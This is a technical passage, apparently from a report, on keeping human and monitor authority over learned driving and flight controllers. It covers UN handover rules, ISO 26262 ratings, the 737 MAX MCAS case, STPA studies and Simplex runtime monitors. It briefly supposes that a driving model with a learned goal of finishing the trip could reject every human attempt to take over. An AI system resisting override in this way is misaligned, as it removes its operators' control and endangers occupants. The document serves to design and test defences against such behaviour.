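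An example shows how much such a limit helps. While keeping a car in its lane, the system may normally produce no more than 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which may build up at no more than 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second. Suppose the system steers wrongly but stays within both limits, with the acceleration rising steadily to its maximum over 0.6 seconds. The car moves 0.18 metres sideways in that time. After about 1.4 seconds it has moved 1.8 metres, enough to put its centre on the lane line. If the acceleration had started at its maximum, this would have taken 1.1 seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to notice and react would still be slightly too late.

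The regulation requires the car to check that drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, partly because drivers holding the wheel may feel the movement and respond sooner. But the figures suggest that the limits alone don't make a steering fault controllable. The manufacturer has to convince the approval authority that the whole combination does. If the limits exist only in the driving computer's software, a fault in that computer may cause the car to exceed them.

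Paragraph 5.2.1 covers conflicts between two pieces of software. An active assistance system may not deactivate or suppress the braking function of an emergency system that has been activated, but it may suppress emergency steering where the rules for that function allow it. The paragraph does not restrict the driver, who can usually interrupt automatic braking with a deliberate action such as pressing the accelerator to the floor.

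Manufacturers must also give the approval authority a detailed description of how the assistance and other systems hand over to one another and which has priority. This description is part of an authority map, and anyone assessing a car can start by asking for it. The override paragraphs help less with the rest of the map because they specify who must prevail but not which component must decide. A by-wire car that sent its pedal signal through the driving computer could pass every override test performed while that computer was working correctly. The requirement that failures stay controllable makes such a design hard to defend, provided that someone asks what happens when the computer is still running but behaving incorrectly.

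### Asking an automated driving system to hand over

When an automated driving system (ADS) is driving, the person in the driver's seat may be reading or asleep, so an immediate handover could leave nobody in control. UN Regulation 185 therefore treats deactivation as a procedure with a beginning, a transition and an end. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, records that UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the regulation's text in June 2026. The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to the site's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

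The rules depend on whether the automated driving system (ADS) relies on a person as its backup. *The UN GTR for ADS*, published by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains the two classes of feature in a global technical regulation. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user, a person who takes over when prompted, while an ADSF-2 feature works without one. Before an ADSF-1 feature hands over, it must check that the fallback user is ready. If that person is missing or doesn't respond, the vehicle performs a fallback to reach the regulation's "mitigated risk condition". It might come to rest in a parking spot, on the hard shoulder or in its own lane.

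A person can also start the procedure by asking the ADS to deactivate. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council read the rule as not requiring the ADS to grant the request at once. According to GlobalAutoRegs, their change request for a meeting in Sydney on 6–9 October 2026 warned that readers could misinterpret the text as requiring the ADS to begin deactivation whenever the user asks. They want the text to state explicitly that an ADSF-2 feature begins deactivation only if it can assess the user as available to drive. Their change request suggests that the adopted wording leaves room for dispute.

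It makes sense for the ADS to keep control at first when someone presses the deactivation button. If a passenger in the motorway car woke up and pressed it by accident, and the ADS gave up control immediately, the car could leave its lane before the passenger reacted. But if the software misjudged the readiness of a fully alert person, the same safeguard would prevent that person from ending a drive that had gone wrong.

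Under other proposals from the same group, the ADS could tell the user to get ready for a system-initiated handover without this counting as the start of the procedure. Once the procedure started, the vehicle would have to suspend films and other distractions that it allowed only because the ADS was driving. It would also have to give a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, as GlobalAutoRegs describes, and strengthen the warning if the user did not begin driving in the expected time.

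The group would also change the test of whether a user is "suitably engaged", which currently involves contact with the steering wheel. The user would instead have to be physically in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the transfer. They could also look at several areas relevant to driving instead of only one. This is a better test of whether someone is driving, since a person can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. But the software would have more to check, and so more chances to reject a transfer by mistake.

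If time runs out and the user is still not engaged, the ADS would have to end the handover and perform a fallback. If the user had requested the deactivation, the ADS could instead resume driving as before. Either way, it would have to tell the user promptly that the handover had ended and why. A separate request covers ADSF-1 features that have too little time for a safe handover or can't complete one. These would have to perform a fallback rather than pass control to an unprepared user.

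The most important proposal for an authority map covers the handover from the automated driving system (ADS) to the user. The ADS would keep the vehicle under safe control until the handover ended, gradually reducing its own steering and braking as the user took over. If this reduction made the vehicle respond unsafely, the ADS could increase its control again. Under a broader proposal in an explanatory paper, the ADS could retake full control if nobody was controlling the vehicle safely.

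If the software works correctly, the proposal would prevent some crashes. For example, the ADS could correct a user who turns the wheel too far after an hour of not driving. Under the arbitrary-output assumption, however, the proposal gives the driving model a new way to override the person in charge. If the model helps to judge whether the user is ready or is steering unsafely, a defect could make it reject every attempt to take over. A learned goal of finishing the trip could have the same effect, because a failed handover would let the ADS go back to driving.

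The proposals could still work, but the readiness check and the transfer of control would have to run on a component that the driving model can't influence and that monitors the driver independently. There would also have to be a limit on how often, or for how long, the ADS could decline to hand over control, after which the backup controller would stop the car. A safe stop is usually an acceptable alternative to taking the wheel for someone who wants to end a bad drive.

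### Vehicles without controls, and stopping from afar

Some automated vehicles have no pedals or steering wheel. Their authority map has no entries for a driver, and the vehicle cannot hand control to anyone on board. A passenger can only ask for a stop. If the stop button sends its signal to the driving software, the occupants have no control that works independently of that software.

Removing the manual controls can also remove lesser restrictions, such as the speed limiter that a driver today can often set to stop the motor from taking the car above a chosen speed. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would require these adjustable limiters to switch off when an ADS feature activates, and would provide special test methods for vehicles without manual controls. Switching the limiter off makes sense because a limit left over from the last human driver may be wrong for the road, but it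 also removes a simple check on the motor. An engineer who had counted on the limiter as protection against a runaway driving model could no longer do so.

People outside the vehicle, such as police officers directing traffic, may also need to command it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which an ADSF-1 vehicle could acceptably respond to an officer by transferring control to the fallback user, or by deactivating the automated driving system (ADS) so that someone can follow the instruction by other means. Neither response would help much in an empty vehicle without controls, unless someone could drive or move it remotely.

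Remote termination lets somebody at a distance disable the features of an automated driving system (ADS) until the order is withdrawn, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a UK paper for the Sydney meeting. The paper sorts the terms for remote support into four groups. The other three are remote driving, remote assistance and remote fleet management, in which staff only observe.

Termination is the only one of these that lets the person at a distance end the software's control without having to drive. A second UK paper lists remote termination among the reasons for a vehicle to reach a mitigated risk condition, so something on board still has to bring the vehicle to a stop. Just cutting the power at 30 m/s could leave it in the middle lane with no steering. If the ADS performs the stop itself, termination works when the ADS is functioning correctly but has to be stopped for another reason,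 such as flooding on its route. It may fail when the ADS is functioning incorrectly, unless the termination command reaches the backup controller through a separate channel.

Such a route would also be a target for attackers because one order could stop a whole fleet, a concern Ruter raised about its Yutong buses. An attacker who could send that order would not need to understand the driving model. The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. The UK's list of drafting problems to fix includes missing provisions on recording remote terminations. Without a record, investigators might be unable to tell whether a vehicle stopped itself or someone else stopped it.

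The link can also be unavailable when it is needed, for instance in a tunnel. The UK paper suggests that future requirements could cover how the ADS behaves when expected remote support does not arrive. For the authority map, it is safest to assume that the remote supervisor can stop the vehicle only sometimes and that on-board protection has to work without that help.

### Whether the person should always prevail

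Aircraft makers disagreed about whether the pilot or the computer should have the last word long before car makers faced the question. On an Airbus fly-by-wire airliner in its normal mode, the computers enforce limits that the pilot can't exceed. On Boeing's fly-by-wire 777 and 787, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but the pilot can still exceed it by using more force.

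Hard limits help most clearly when a pilot has to climb suddenly to avoid a mountain. An Airbus pilot can immediately pull the stick all the way back without fear of stalling, while a pilot without such limits has to judge how much the aircraft can take. But the computers that enforce the limits can be wrong about what the aircraft is doing. In October 2008, off Western Australia, a function meant to protect a Qantas Airbus A330 acted on false data from one sensor unit, and the flight-control computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than a hundred people.

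Boeing's approach also has a supporting case. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines 747 lost control over the Pacific, pulled out of a dive at about 5 g, twice the load the designers had allowed for, and landed safely. Hard limits might have made the recovery too slow, but they might also have prevented the roll that began the dive. Engineers also can't infer how a particular function behaves from a manufacturer's general philosophy. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' commands.

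Letting the human override the system is harder to do safely in cars than in airliners, because drivers have far less training than pilots. A Tesla crashed in Texas in June 2026 after its driver overrode Tesla's system by pressing the accelerator, according to preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Regulation 171 does not apply in the United States, but its accelerator rule also gives the driver priority. The findings show that this priority does not guarantee safety, but the board issued them before determining a cause, so they don't show that the system would have prevented the crash if it had kept control.

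An accelerator sensor can't tell a decision from a mistake. A driver may press the pedal to escape a lorry that is about to hit the car from behind, or press it in the belief that it is the brake. Let $p$ be the probability that the driver is right when driver and software disagree, $H$ the harm from refusing a driver who is right, and $S$ the harm from obeying one who is wrong. Obeying the driver causes less harm on average when

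$$p > \frac{S}{H + S}.$$

A car might reasonably treat its accelerator and brake pedals differently, because the harm from wrongly obeying or refusing the driver differs between them. Suppose that wrongly obeying an accelerator press towards a stationary queue would do ten times as much harm as wrongly refusing it. The driver should then have the last word only if they are right more than about 91% of the time. For the brake pedal, the proportions may be reversed, since unnecessary braking usually does less harm than a refusal to brake. If wrongly refusing is ten times worse, the driver should have the last word even if they are right only 10% of the time. These ratios are invented, and real ones would depend on the speed and traffic.

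The car could also do something between obeying and refusing. Following Boeing's example, it could resist an accelerator press towards an obstacle, warn the driver, and give way if the driver pressed again or held the pedal down. This would delay its response, and at 30 m/s a car travels 30 metres in each second of delay. The delay matters less to a driver who has confused the pedals than to one trying to get off a level crossing.

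The calculation assumes that the software makes errors at a steady rate. Under the arbitrary-output assumption, however, the driving model may be wrong in exactly the situations where a person tries to intervene, and its past performance is a poor guide to those. This is a good reason not to let the driving model overrule the operator, however well it usually drives. The objection is much weaker for a short program whose rule engineers can read and check, such as one that delays acceleration towards a stationary object.

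The person doesn't have to be able to override every piece of software in the vehicle. Regulation 171 already allows for this when the driver isn't paying attention. If a driver keeps looking away, the car must warn within 5 seconds, strengthen the warning within another 3, and begin a safe stop no more than 10 seconds after that. At 30 m/s, the car travels 540 metres in those 18 seconds. A driver who looks up and takes the controls before the stop begins can keep driving. This seems the right order of authority, as long as the driving model isn't the component that counts the seconds.

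## Rating each hazard and setting the allowed failure rate

An authority map shows which components could accelerate the motorway car, but not how much care each one needs. To decide that, carmakers do a hazard analysis, which starts with a list of hazards. A hazard is something the whole vehicle could do that would hurt someone, such as accelerating when it should not, whatever the cause. Carmakers rate each hazard and use the rating to decide how rigorously to develop the parts involved and how often the hardware may fail.

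Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2020) carried out such an analysis of an electric car for NHTSA in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*. They produced seven safety goals for the vehicle and 202 safety requirements for the accelerator system. One of their hazards is uncontrolled propulsion, which is also a good one to rate for the motorway car.

### Rating full acceleration on a motorway

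ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in a car's electronics, rates a hazard on three scales.

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of drivers could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% could |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
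| 4 | (no such level) | Over 10% of driving time | (no such level) |

The three ratings together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard lists the combinations in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Any lower total requires only ordinary quality management (QM).

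Suppose an automated driving system (ADS) is driving at 30 m/s, 45 metres behind another car at the same speed, and the person in the driver's seat is asleep. The driving model commands full acceleration, 4 m/s². After $t$ seconds the gap has shrunk by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4t^2 = 2t^2$ metres, so the car hits the one ahead after about 4.7 seconds, at a relative speed of 19 m/s. People could easily die, so the severity is S3. Motorway driving takes up more than a tenth of many cars' driving time, so the exposure is E4. Nobody is watching the road, so the controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, which gives the hazard ASIL D.

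With driver assistance the first two ratings stay the same, but now somebody is supposed to be watching. Suppose the driver brakes after $t$ seconds while the motor keeps pushing, so that the car slows at only 4 m/s². (A function that cuts the motor when the driver brakes doesn't count yet, because the standard rates the hazard before crediting the system's own safeguards.) The car is by then closing at $4t$ m/s and needs a further $(4t)^2/(2 \times 4) = 2t^2$ metres to match the speed of the car ahead. The driver avoids the collision if

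$$2t^2 + 2t^2 < 45, \quad \text{so} \quad t < 3.35 \text{ seconds}.$$

The controllability rating then depends on how many drivers would brake within 3.35 seconds. The hazard is rated ASIL B if 99% would, ASIL C if 95% would, and ASIL D again if 85% would. An alert driver can comfortably brake in that time, but Regulation 171 lets a driver look away for up to 5 seconds before the first warning. A manufacturer that assumes drivers are attentive can therefore justify ASIL B instead of ASIL D for the same motor and software.

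Analysts also have discretion in rating exposure. If an analyst rates only "approaching a stationary queue on a motorway", which perhaps takes up less than 1% of driving time, E4 becomes E2 and ASIL D becomes ASIL B, although the car is no safer. The standard warns against dividing situations this finely. Becker and colleagues also observe that the level can depend on the situations in which a feature operates, and that assessments vary. When judging a hazard analysis, it helps to check how the analysts chose the situations before looking at the ASILs.

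Setting the safety goals, an even earlier step, can also go wrong. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper on in-wheel electric motors, concludes that if the safety goals are incorrect, it doesn't matter if the ASIL is wrong too. Suppose the goal for the motorway car were "the motor shall not accelerate the car unless the driving model requests it". A perfect ASIL D motor controller would meet that goal and still drive the car into the queue if the model requested it. A better goal is that the car shall never accelerate to a speed from which it can't stop within the clear road ahead.

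### From the rating to a failure rate

The standard's target for ASIL D is fewer than $10^{-8}$ dangerous random hardware failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. The target for ASIL C allows ten times as many. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year, the ASIL D target allows up to three such failures a year for each safety goal.

Engineers check whether a design meets the target by adding up the failure rates of its parts. Suppose the chips that control the motor develop 500 faults per billion hours that could cause full acceleration. If a safeguard catches 99% of these in time, 5 per billion hours remain, which is within the limit of 10. If it catches only 97%, 15 remain and the design misses the target.

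Aviation works with four categories, and the guidance for large aircraft attaches a rate to each.

| Category | Typical effect | Allowed rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or noticeably more work | $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ |

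The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough budget. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators supposed that an aircraft has around 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

Under a second rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. This rule matters a great deal for the 737 MAX.

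### Why the rate does not cover software

These targets work for random faults, such as a cracked solder joint, because engineers can measure how often joints crack. But a systematic fault, such as the mistyped minus sign, gives the wrong answer every time the line runs.

One can still define a software failure rate as the rate at which the vehicle meets situations that trigger the error. Suppose a driving model mistakes overturned lorries for open road, and the car meets one every 100,000 hours. Its failure rate from this cause is $10^{-5}$ per hour. The same car with the same software might meet three in a week of storms. The rate depends on the roads as much as on the model, and it goes out of date when the maker retrains the network. It's useful for comparing crash records on similar roads, but unlike a joint's failure rate, it isn't a property of the part itself.

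For a learned goal even this breaks down, because nobody knows how often the triggering situations will arise or whether past driving contained any.

ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for software. Instead, a higher integrity level requires more rigorous work, such as stricter reviews and more thorough tests of the code. Aviation takes the same approach. A maker who claims that a driving model "meets $10^{-8}$" either has misunderstood the target or is referring to the chips the model runs on.

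### Giving the driving model no credit

The motorway car therefore has an ASIL D hazard, but nobody knows how to develop its neural network to ASIL D. Much of the rigour ASIL D requires consists of tracing each written requirement to the code that implements it, and a neural network has no such code.

The standard allows a way round this called decomposition. Engineers may split a requirement between two components if either one alone would prevent the hazard. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, one ASIL C and one ASIL A, or one ASIL D and one QM. The last split suits a driving model. The model is rated QM, meaning the safety argument does not rely on it, and the monitor must meet ASIL D in full.

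Under the arbitrary-output assumption, the designers treat a dangerous command from the model as certain, so the monitor and everything it relies on must reach the target alone. Suppose the designers instead assumed that the model commands something dangerous once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor misses one dangerous command in 10,000. Multiplying the two would give $10^{-8}$ per hour, exactly the ASIL D figure, but the calculation is invalid because software doesn't have the first kind of rate.

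The components the monitor relies on include the sensors that measure the distance ahead, the switch that cuts the model off, the backup controller and the brakes. If the monitor uses a second neural network to find obstacles, the safety argument again depends on a learned component. Decomposition also doesn't change the target for hardware failures, because it relaxes only how rigorously the parts must be developed.

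The split is valid only if the two components are independent, meaning that no fault in the model can disturb the monitor and no shared cause can disable both. Otherwise, the standard requires the driving model to meet ASIL D. A maker that relies on decomposition should therefore be able to produce an analysis of everything the two components share, including power, memory, clock, sensors and updates.

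### Looking for unsafe commands from working parts

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers accidents in which everything works as designed, which a hazard analysis limited to broken parts will miss, as well as those caused by broken parts. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, trace STPA to an accident model that treats safety as a control problem.

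The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Then they draw who controls what and what information comes back. For every command in the drawing, they ask when it would be unsafe in each of four ways, and finally what could make the controller behave like that. For the motorway car's brake command, the four ways might be:

- The model doesn't brake when there is a queue ahead.
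- It brakes hard on an empty road with a lorry close behind.
- It brakes one second, or 30 metres, too late.
- It releases the brakes before the car has stopped.

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) gives an example of what the last step can find, in which an uncrewed aircraft keeps aborting its landing while its fuel runs low. No part has failed, and the software and the remote operator both respond reasonably to the information they have. The software can't measure the crosswind at the runway, so it estimates the wind from how far the aircraft slips sideways at altitude, and aborts as soon as the estimate is too high. The operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, and the screen shows nothing about crosswind. The operator therefore expects a landing, requests another attempt when the aircraft aborts, and orders a forced landing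 too late.

Bowers's squadron used the method before a July 2023 flight test of the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. For the analysis, the team made the arbitrary-output assumption, treating the network as a black box that "could do anything at any time", and asked whether the protections around it would be sufficient.

Bowers and Thomas concluded that the protections were effective but imperfect. The aircraft's flight computer clipped each of the network's commands to a permitted range, but it didn't check combinations of commands or keep track of earlier ones, so the network could have rocked the aircraft harder and harder with commands that were each within limits. Another mechanism disabled the network if the aircraft went outside set altitudes and speeds, but the team couldn't easily change those limits and could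 test the mechanism only by flying up to the real ones. The remote pilot's display showed an "autonomy mode" that did not always mean the network was in control, which is a serious problem for someone whose job is to take over from it. Bowers and Thomas note that the design was already fixed, so the team had to use test procedures to address some problems, and they recommend doing the analysis during design.

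*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives a more detailed example. It analyses a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind a crewed aircraft. The test would use either a Learjet or the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out experimental flight controls. One monitor would correct any command that led towards a collision or out of the test area. A second would hand control to a safety pilot if the aircraft exceeded limits such as those on speed and angle.

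The analysts examined each signal between these components. The network might send a dangerous command because its training ignored a limit. The monitor might also send one, for example if it gives a speed in feet per second to a component that uses knots, or finishes its calculation too late. A crew member might switch the monitor off and on again when the aircraft was already too close to the other one, so that the monitor started from a state it was not designed for. The analysts turned these findings into requirements. For instance, the component that chooses between the two sources of commands must default to the safety pilot if the monitor stops sending signals.

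Engineers have since tried parts of this arrangement separately. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a monitor correcting a neural network in a simulation of the X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports real flights in which a related system on the aircraft completed all 14 of its test points. A human, not an AI, gave the commands on those flights, and at some test points a pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. AI has also flown the X-62A. According to The Air Current, those AI flights relied for protection on a system from the 1990s that checks more than 200 limits. Edwards Air Force Base says the safety pilots on board also had an independent way to disengage the AI.

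### The 737 MAX, a rating that failed

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS contained no machine learning, and its code did what the specification required.

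MCAS took the angle from one of the aircraft's two sensors and did not compare it with the other. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the most that MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

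Boeing rated unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains why Boeing chose this rating. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, immediately counter it with the ordinary controls, and treat repeated movements as a runaway stabiliser. Pilots had memorised a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which ends with switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing's assumptions followed guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing also had pilots try the failure in a simulator, and after the 2016 revision it repeated the assessment and kept the rating.

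The simulator sessions reproduced the stabiliser's movement without the sensor fault that would cause it, so the pilots saw only one problem. On a real aircraft, the sensor's false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and brought up warnings that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. This happened more than 20 times over the last six minutes or so, until the crew no longer fully countered the movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

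On the previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. Their captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return, then left it off for the rest of the flight and landed safely. So Boeing's assumption wasn't absurd, though even this crew needed several activations to work out that they should leave the trim off.

After the crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the symptoms and emphasised the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them after the second activation, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. About half a minute before the aircraft hit the ground, the electric trim was working again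 and MCAS moved the stabiliser once more. All 157 people on board died.

The rating determined which designs were acceptable. A "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a single sensor can meet that limit. Boeing was in effect relying on the pilots' expected reaction instead of a second sensor. If it had not counted on their help, Boeing would have rated the same event catastrophic, and the rule against single failures would have excluded a design with one sensor, however reliable.

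### Counting the operator as a safeguard

If a fault occurs at a rate $f$ and the operator fails to save the vehicle with probability $p$, accidents occur at the rate $f \times p$. With $f = 10^{-5}$ per hour, an accident rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour requires $p = 10^{-4}$, so crews would have to succeed 9,999 times in 10,000. Of the three crews who faced the MCAS fault, one succeeded. Three flights are far too few to estimate $p$, but even if crews failed one time in a hundred, the accident rate would be a hundred times too high.

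The value of $p$ also depends on the fault. The false sensor reading both activated MCAS and set off the alarms that made the fault hard to diagnose. An internal Boeing document that became public after the crashes put the typical pilot reaction time at about four seconds and recorded that a reaction slower than ten seconds had proved catastrophic. Some Boeing employees therefore knew how much the outcome depended on how fast pilots reacted. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed, according to Flight Safety Foundation.

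The NTSB asked manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and asked the FAA to develop validated ways of predicting how pilots respond. Both steps would improve the assumptions about pilot response, but the need for them also shows how weak the basis for those assumptions was. A joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that no method existed for calculating the probability of human error with a particular design.

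A supervising driver is a worse safeguard than an airline pilot. The driver has had no simulator training, may have done nothing for an hour, and in the motorway example has 3.35 seconds to react. The cautious course is to rate the hazard first as if nobody will intervene. If the maker then claims C2 or C1, it should have to show that ordinary drivers brake in time when surprised by the fault and all its accompanying warnings. Testing drivers who know what is coming would repeat the mistake Boeing made in its simulator.

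The car should still have a brake pedal, and the driver should keep their authority over the car, because a driver who reacts may prevent a crash the designers never thought of. But the monitor has to be good enough that safety doesn't depend on the driver reacting, since the driver may be looking at a phone.

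## Building an independent monitor that can take control away

If safety can't depend on the driver reacting, the monitor has to cut off the driving model by itself, early enough for the backup controller to stop the car. Engineers usually use a design called the Simplex architecture, which belongs to a wider family called runtime assurance. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered Simplex. Its original purpose was to let engineers test complex new controllers safely on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

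### One cycle of the monitor

In the motorway car, the monitor runs ten times a second. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Sensors measure the car's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle in its lane.
2. The driving model and the backup controller each calculate a command.
3. The monitor predicts the car's state a tenth of a second later if the driving model's command goes through, and checks whether the backup controller could still stop the car from there.
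4. If it could, a switch passes the driving model's command to the brakes and motor. Otherwise the switch passes the backup controller's command.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller does the skilled driving, but it can affect the vehicle only while the check succeeds. The backup controller can be much less capable. In the motorway car, it only has to brake in its lane, so engineers can keep the program short enough to check completely.

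Separate computers would keep the driving model from interfering with the monitor or the switch, but they add weight and cost. Nesti and colleagues put everything on one chip and divided it with a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems and gives each its own share of the processors and memory. The neural network ran in one compartment, and the monitor, the backup controller, and the sensor and actuator software ran in the other, so the system could switch to the backup even if the network's output arrived late. They tested this on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. Both compartments still depend on the same chip and power supply, so this protects better against a misbehaving network than against a hardware failure.

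### Switching while the backup can still succeed

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that a monitor that checked only the next moment would act too late, because vehicles have inertia. If it checked only a tenth of a second ahead, it would let the motorway car get within 3 metres of the queue. Even with instant full braking, the car would hit the queue at 29 m/s.

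Being slightly late is also dangerous. The car needs 62 metres to stop. Suppose the backup controller takes over at 50 metres. The car travels 6 metres while the brakes build up force, which leaves 44 metres of full braking, and it reaches the queue at

$$\sqrt{30^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 44} = 14 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 50 km/h. At the car's original speed, those missing 12 metres correspond to 0.4 seconds.

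For a car approaching stationary traffic, a short formula gives the last moment at which the backup can succeed. For more complicated situations, Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches. Engineers can calculate all recoverable states in advance, which reduces the computing needed on the road but becomes intractable when the vehicle's state has many variables. Or the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during the drive and check that it stays clear of obstacles. This handles changing surroundings better, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

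*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives a quick switching test in advance from a barrier certificate, a function that separates recoverable states from unsafe ones. In simulations of a small electricity network, the switch occurred only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller's inputs. A monitor can therefore let a learned controller operate with little interference, provided that engineers have good equations for the system, as they do for a car's brakes but not for the behavior of other people on the road.

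### Handing control back

Once the backup controller has dealt with the danger, the system needs a rule for when to return control to the neural network that normally drives. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives rules for switching in both directions on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop, and the rules add 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for gaps between its sensors. The backup therefore takes over if the network's next command would bring a rover at top speed within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which keeps control from switching back and forth at the boundary.

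The original Simplex designs were stricter and kept the advanced controller disabled until a person re-enabled it. The F-16's ground-collision system falls between the two, because it holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

The choice of hand-back rule can affect safety on a motorway. Phan and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter because another dangerous command would trigger the switch again, which is right for a rover with nothing behind it. But if a driving model commanded full acceleration each time it regained control, the car would surge and brake, and a following driver might run into it. Each time a faulty model regains control, it could also bring the car into a situation that the monitor handles badly.

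A sensible rule for a car would depend on what caused the intervention. If another driver cut in, the driving model could resume control once the gap was large enough. If the driving model commanded acceleration towards a clearly visible queue, the backup controller should finish the stop and the model should stay disconnected until somebody has examined the recording.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

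Full braking at the last possible moment is unpleasant for passengers and risky when a lorry is close behind. A filter avoids this by changing the driving model's command as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues describe a common type, the active set invariance filter, which is easiest to explain using the motorway car.

Let $d$ be the distance to the queue, $v$ the car's speed and $b$ the deceleration its brakes can provide. Leaving out the delay before the brakes bite, the distance to spare after an emergency stop would be

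$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The filter lets $h$ shrink, but only in proportion to its size:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

Engineers choose the constant $\alpha$. As $h$ gets smaller it has to shrink more slowly, so it never falls below zero. For this car, the condition puts a ceiling on the acceleration $u$:

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

If the driving model requests less than the ceiling, its command goes through unchanged. If it requests more, the filter reduces the command to the ceiling. With $b = 8$ m/s² and $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, a car travelling at 30 m/s gets these limits:

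| Distance to queue | Distance to spare, $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 146 m | 90 m | 4 m/s² |
| 116 m | 60 m | 0 |
| 86 m | 30 m | −4 m/s² |
| 56 m | 0 | −8 m/s² |

A switch would leave the driving model unrestricted until 67 metres and then brake at full force. The filter starts to restrict the model at 146 metres and slows the car gradually. A larger $\alpha$ makes the filter act later and more abruptly.

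The filter works only if some permitted command always exists. On a wet road that allows 4 m/s² of braking, the car can't do what the last row of the table requires, so the filter has to use the lower figure for $b$ from the start. The filter also needs more computing power than a switch.

Under the arbitrary-output assumption, a switch has an advantage over a filter because the driving model has no influence on the car once the switch acts. With a filter, the model still controls everything the condition doesn't restrict, which in this example includes the steering. A designer can use a filter for ordinary corrections and a switch behind it for the cases the filter fails to contain. The hypothetical X-62A formation test combined its two monitors this way.

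### Unverified backups and retrained networks

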